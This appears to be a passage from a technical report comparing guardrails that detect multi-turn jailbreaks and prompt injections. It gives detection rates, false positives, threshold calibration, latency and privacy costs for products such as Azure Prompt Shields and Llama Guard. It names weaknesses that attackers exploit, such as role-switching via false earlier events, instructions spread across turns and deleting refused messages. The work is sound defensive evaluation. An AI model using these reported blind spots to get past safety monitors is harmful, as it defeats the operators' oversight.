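On Parloa's own set of 1,803 conversations, the guard caught 91.2% of attacks. It was weakest on attempts to switch roles, where it mostly missed callers who mentioned a false earlier event in ordinary speech. It also flagged 4.7% of legitimate callers. Luque Pérez writes that this added no friction, which is hard to believe if the company blocks those calls.

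A guardrail can store a conversation without analysing it for attacks. Cisco's *Multi-turn context* describes a buffer in the company's DefenseClaw guardrail that by default keeps the last ten turns of up to 200 sessions, for up to 30 minutes each. A function can count repeated injection-like phrases in the buffer. But Cisco tells its documentation writers not to call this a multi-turn detector, because the guardrail's checks work on whatever messages they receive and the buffer is a separate component. A buyer who sees "conversation context" in a feature list should therefore ask which detector uses it.

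NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has two jailbreak heuristics that measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Corll notes that both work on single turns. Since NeMo Guardrails is a framework, a company could presumably add a check that uses the conversation history. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety model accepts earlier turns, but it did poorly in the *Conf-Guard* tests. When it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, 41.9% to 68.5% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the test set.

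### More history does not always help

The same tests compared a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns. When it judged replies, including the earlier turns made it worse on five of the six test sets. On one, the share of successful attacks rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *DeepContext* that four language models did no better with the full conversation than with its last five turns, and three did worse. They think a long harmless opening distracts the model from the few messages that matter.

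Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, found by contrast that their detector was more accurate with all the user's messages so far than with the latest one alone. The attacks in their test replace words according to a code and spread the instructions over several turns, so a single message may make little sense. They also trained the detector on complete prompts from the same collection, and an accumulated history resembles those prompts more closely than a single message does. As in Liu's audit of injection detectors, a detector seems to work best on text in the form it was trained on.

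Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a detector for this form. The researchers work at the security company Zscaler. Their detector handles a conversation in three steps:

1. A small language model converts each message separately into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. A second network compares the summaries, taking account of their order and who wrote each message. It can also go back to individual words.
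3. The detector outputs one probability for the whole conversation.

They trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The harmless half includes conversations written to resemble attacks, with polite follow-ups and questions that become gradually more complex. The test used another 14,038 conversations:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained conversation detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
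| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Same message encoder, with the summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because both detectors start with the same kind of message encoder. The detector that compares the messages with one another caught 16.5 percentage points more attacks than the one that averages them. The advantage over Claude is less certain. Hu and colleagues removed overlapping conversations, but most of the harmless conversations in training and testing still came from the same public collections, which may have favoured their detector.

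A program can also score well on a conversation test without recognizing attacks. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that in a collection called CoSafe, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison example had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. They therefore built a test in which every conversation has eight user messages and each attack is paired with a harmless conversation on the same topic.

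They also tested detectors on human-written attacks, with three user messages in every conversation. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, a detector trained only on their synthetic conversations scored 0.919. Without special training for this test, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and a small version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. But a larger Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of multi-turn attacks in Albrethsen and colleagues' test, so a high score on one kind of attack is weak evidence of how well a detector catches others.

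#### Choosing a threshold

*Conf-Guard* is a method for choosing the threshold. A company collects some multi-turn attacks, marks the point in each where the harmful answer appears, and finds the most lenient threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop at least 61 × 0.9 = 54.9 of them, which rounds up to 55. The method then guarantees at least a 90% probability that the guardrail will stop a new attack in time, provided the new attack comes from the same mix as the 60.

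The guarantee covers missed attacks but not false alarms, so a guardrail that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. The guarantee can fail when attackers change their methods. In a test with attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the guardrail reached its target in most cases but not all. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) adds that even guardrails that judge whole sessions remain substantially vulnerable to adaptive attackers such as X-Teaming.

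### Tests of commercial products

Waibl and colleagues did not test multi-turn attacks, so their figures for Lakera Guard do not show how it handles a long conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues tested products from three large cloud providers on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. They work for Highflame, which developed DeepContext, the first detector in the table. The false-positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

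| Product | Attacks caught | False positives (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | About 4% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 54% | About 8% |
| AWS prompt-attack guardrails | 40% | About 19% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 11% | About 2% |

Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the cloud products' low scores to judging prompts in isolation, but their own single-message test casts doubt on this. In that test, where there was no history to consider, Azure's product caught none of the harmful prompts and Amazon's caught 4%. Both products look for prompt attacks, and the test may have contained many harmful requests that they were not built to flag. Some of DeepContext's training data also came from the same collections as the test, though not from the same conversations.

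Cisco says its product, AI Defense, classifies "the intent and active direction of each conversation". Cisco reports false-positive rates of 2.3% to 5.8% across nine languages on a test set based mainly on real chats, but gives no separate result for attacks that develop over several turns. It expects much lower rates in production because most traffic there is harmless. But a false-positive rate is measured only on harmless traffic, so fewer attacks would not reduce it. The rate would fall only if customers' harmless messages were easier to recognise than those in the test.

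None of these tests includes Lakera Guard or Lasso. A company considering either product would have to run its own conversations through it, calling it at every step with the conversation history included.

### Time, cost and privacy

A guardrail that screens the whole history processes more text with each turn. If each turn in a 20-turn chat has 300 tokens, screening only the latest turn processes 6,000 tokens in total, compared with 46,500 for a ten-turn window and 63,000 for the full history. Lakera says its response time depends on content length, but that it keeps the delay under a cap by splitting long content and screening the pieces in parallel.

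Developers have reduced this work in several ways. Hu and colleagues' detector summarises each message separately, so it doesn't compare every word in the conversation with every other word. DeepContext keeps a fixed set of numbers that it updates after each turn, so it never reprocesses old messages. Albrethsen and colleagues report that it takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a GPU and 474 on an ordinary processor.

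Parloa runs its guard at the same time as the main model. The guard took a median of 284 milliseconds, while the main model usually takes one to three seconds, so callers rarely wait for the guard. OpenAI measured 1.5 seconds for its own check, which used the same judge model, GPT-4.1 mini. Parloa's reserved computing capacity may explain part of the difference, but the prompts and conversations also differed.

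Keeping the history also creates a privacy problem. If the shop uses a hosted guardrail and sends the full conversation each time, an address that a customer typed in the first message goes to the provider again on every later turn. Parloa replaces raw tool output with short notes, such as one saying that the agent called an identity check. This keeps the contents of customer records out of the guard's input. It also cut the number of tokens by about 40% and gives attackers no detailed format to imitate.

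A reader would learn less at a glance from DeepContext's stored numbers than from a transcript, and its developers suggest that companies could monitor the numbers instead of reviewing large text logs. But staff could not tell from the numbers why the guardrail had blocked someone. Encryption does not yet solve the privacy problem. *HE-Guardrail* describes a guardrail for models that work on encrypted text, but leaves encrypted conversation histories to future research.

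### Spotting repeated attempts

Companies can also look for suspicious users instead of suspicious conversations. An application can attach a session ID, a user ID or an IP address to each call to Lakera Guard. Lakera says these labels can help identify suspicious users or patterns of behaviour, but does not say that they affect the verdict on a message. Akto's *Session Guardrails* describes a product that links calls through a session ID, but customers have to ask Akto to enable this.

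A guardrail's log of flagged requests can reveal attempts that are no longer in the conversation. If an attacker backtracks after a refusal by deleting the refused message, a detector that receives only the edited history will miss that message, but the log will still have the flagged request.

Counting flags works much better than adding up small suspicions, because an ordinary message usually adds nothing to the count. Suppose the shop reviews any customer who sets off three flags. If 0.5% of harmless messages are flagged by mistake, and the errors are independent, only about one in 7,500 customers who send 20 harmless messages would reach three flags. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 50% chance of being flagged, would reach three about 95% of the time.

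Real errors are not independent, however. A customer who restores antique guns might set off the weapons category in every message, so a person should read the flagged messages before the shop closes an account. An IP address is weaker evidence than a user ID because everyone in an office may share one, though an attacker can get a new user ID by opening another account. Counting flags also doesn't help when the guardrail flags none of the messages in a conversation. To protect the confidential price list, the shop could instead limit how many trade prices the assistant may give each customer per month, across all their chats.
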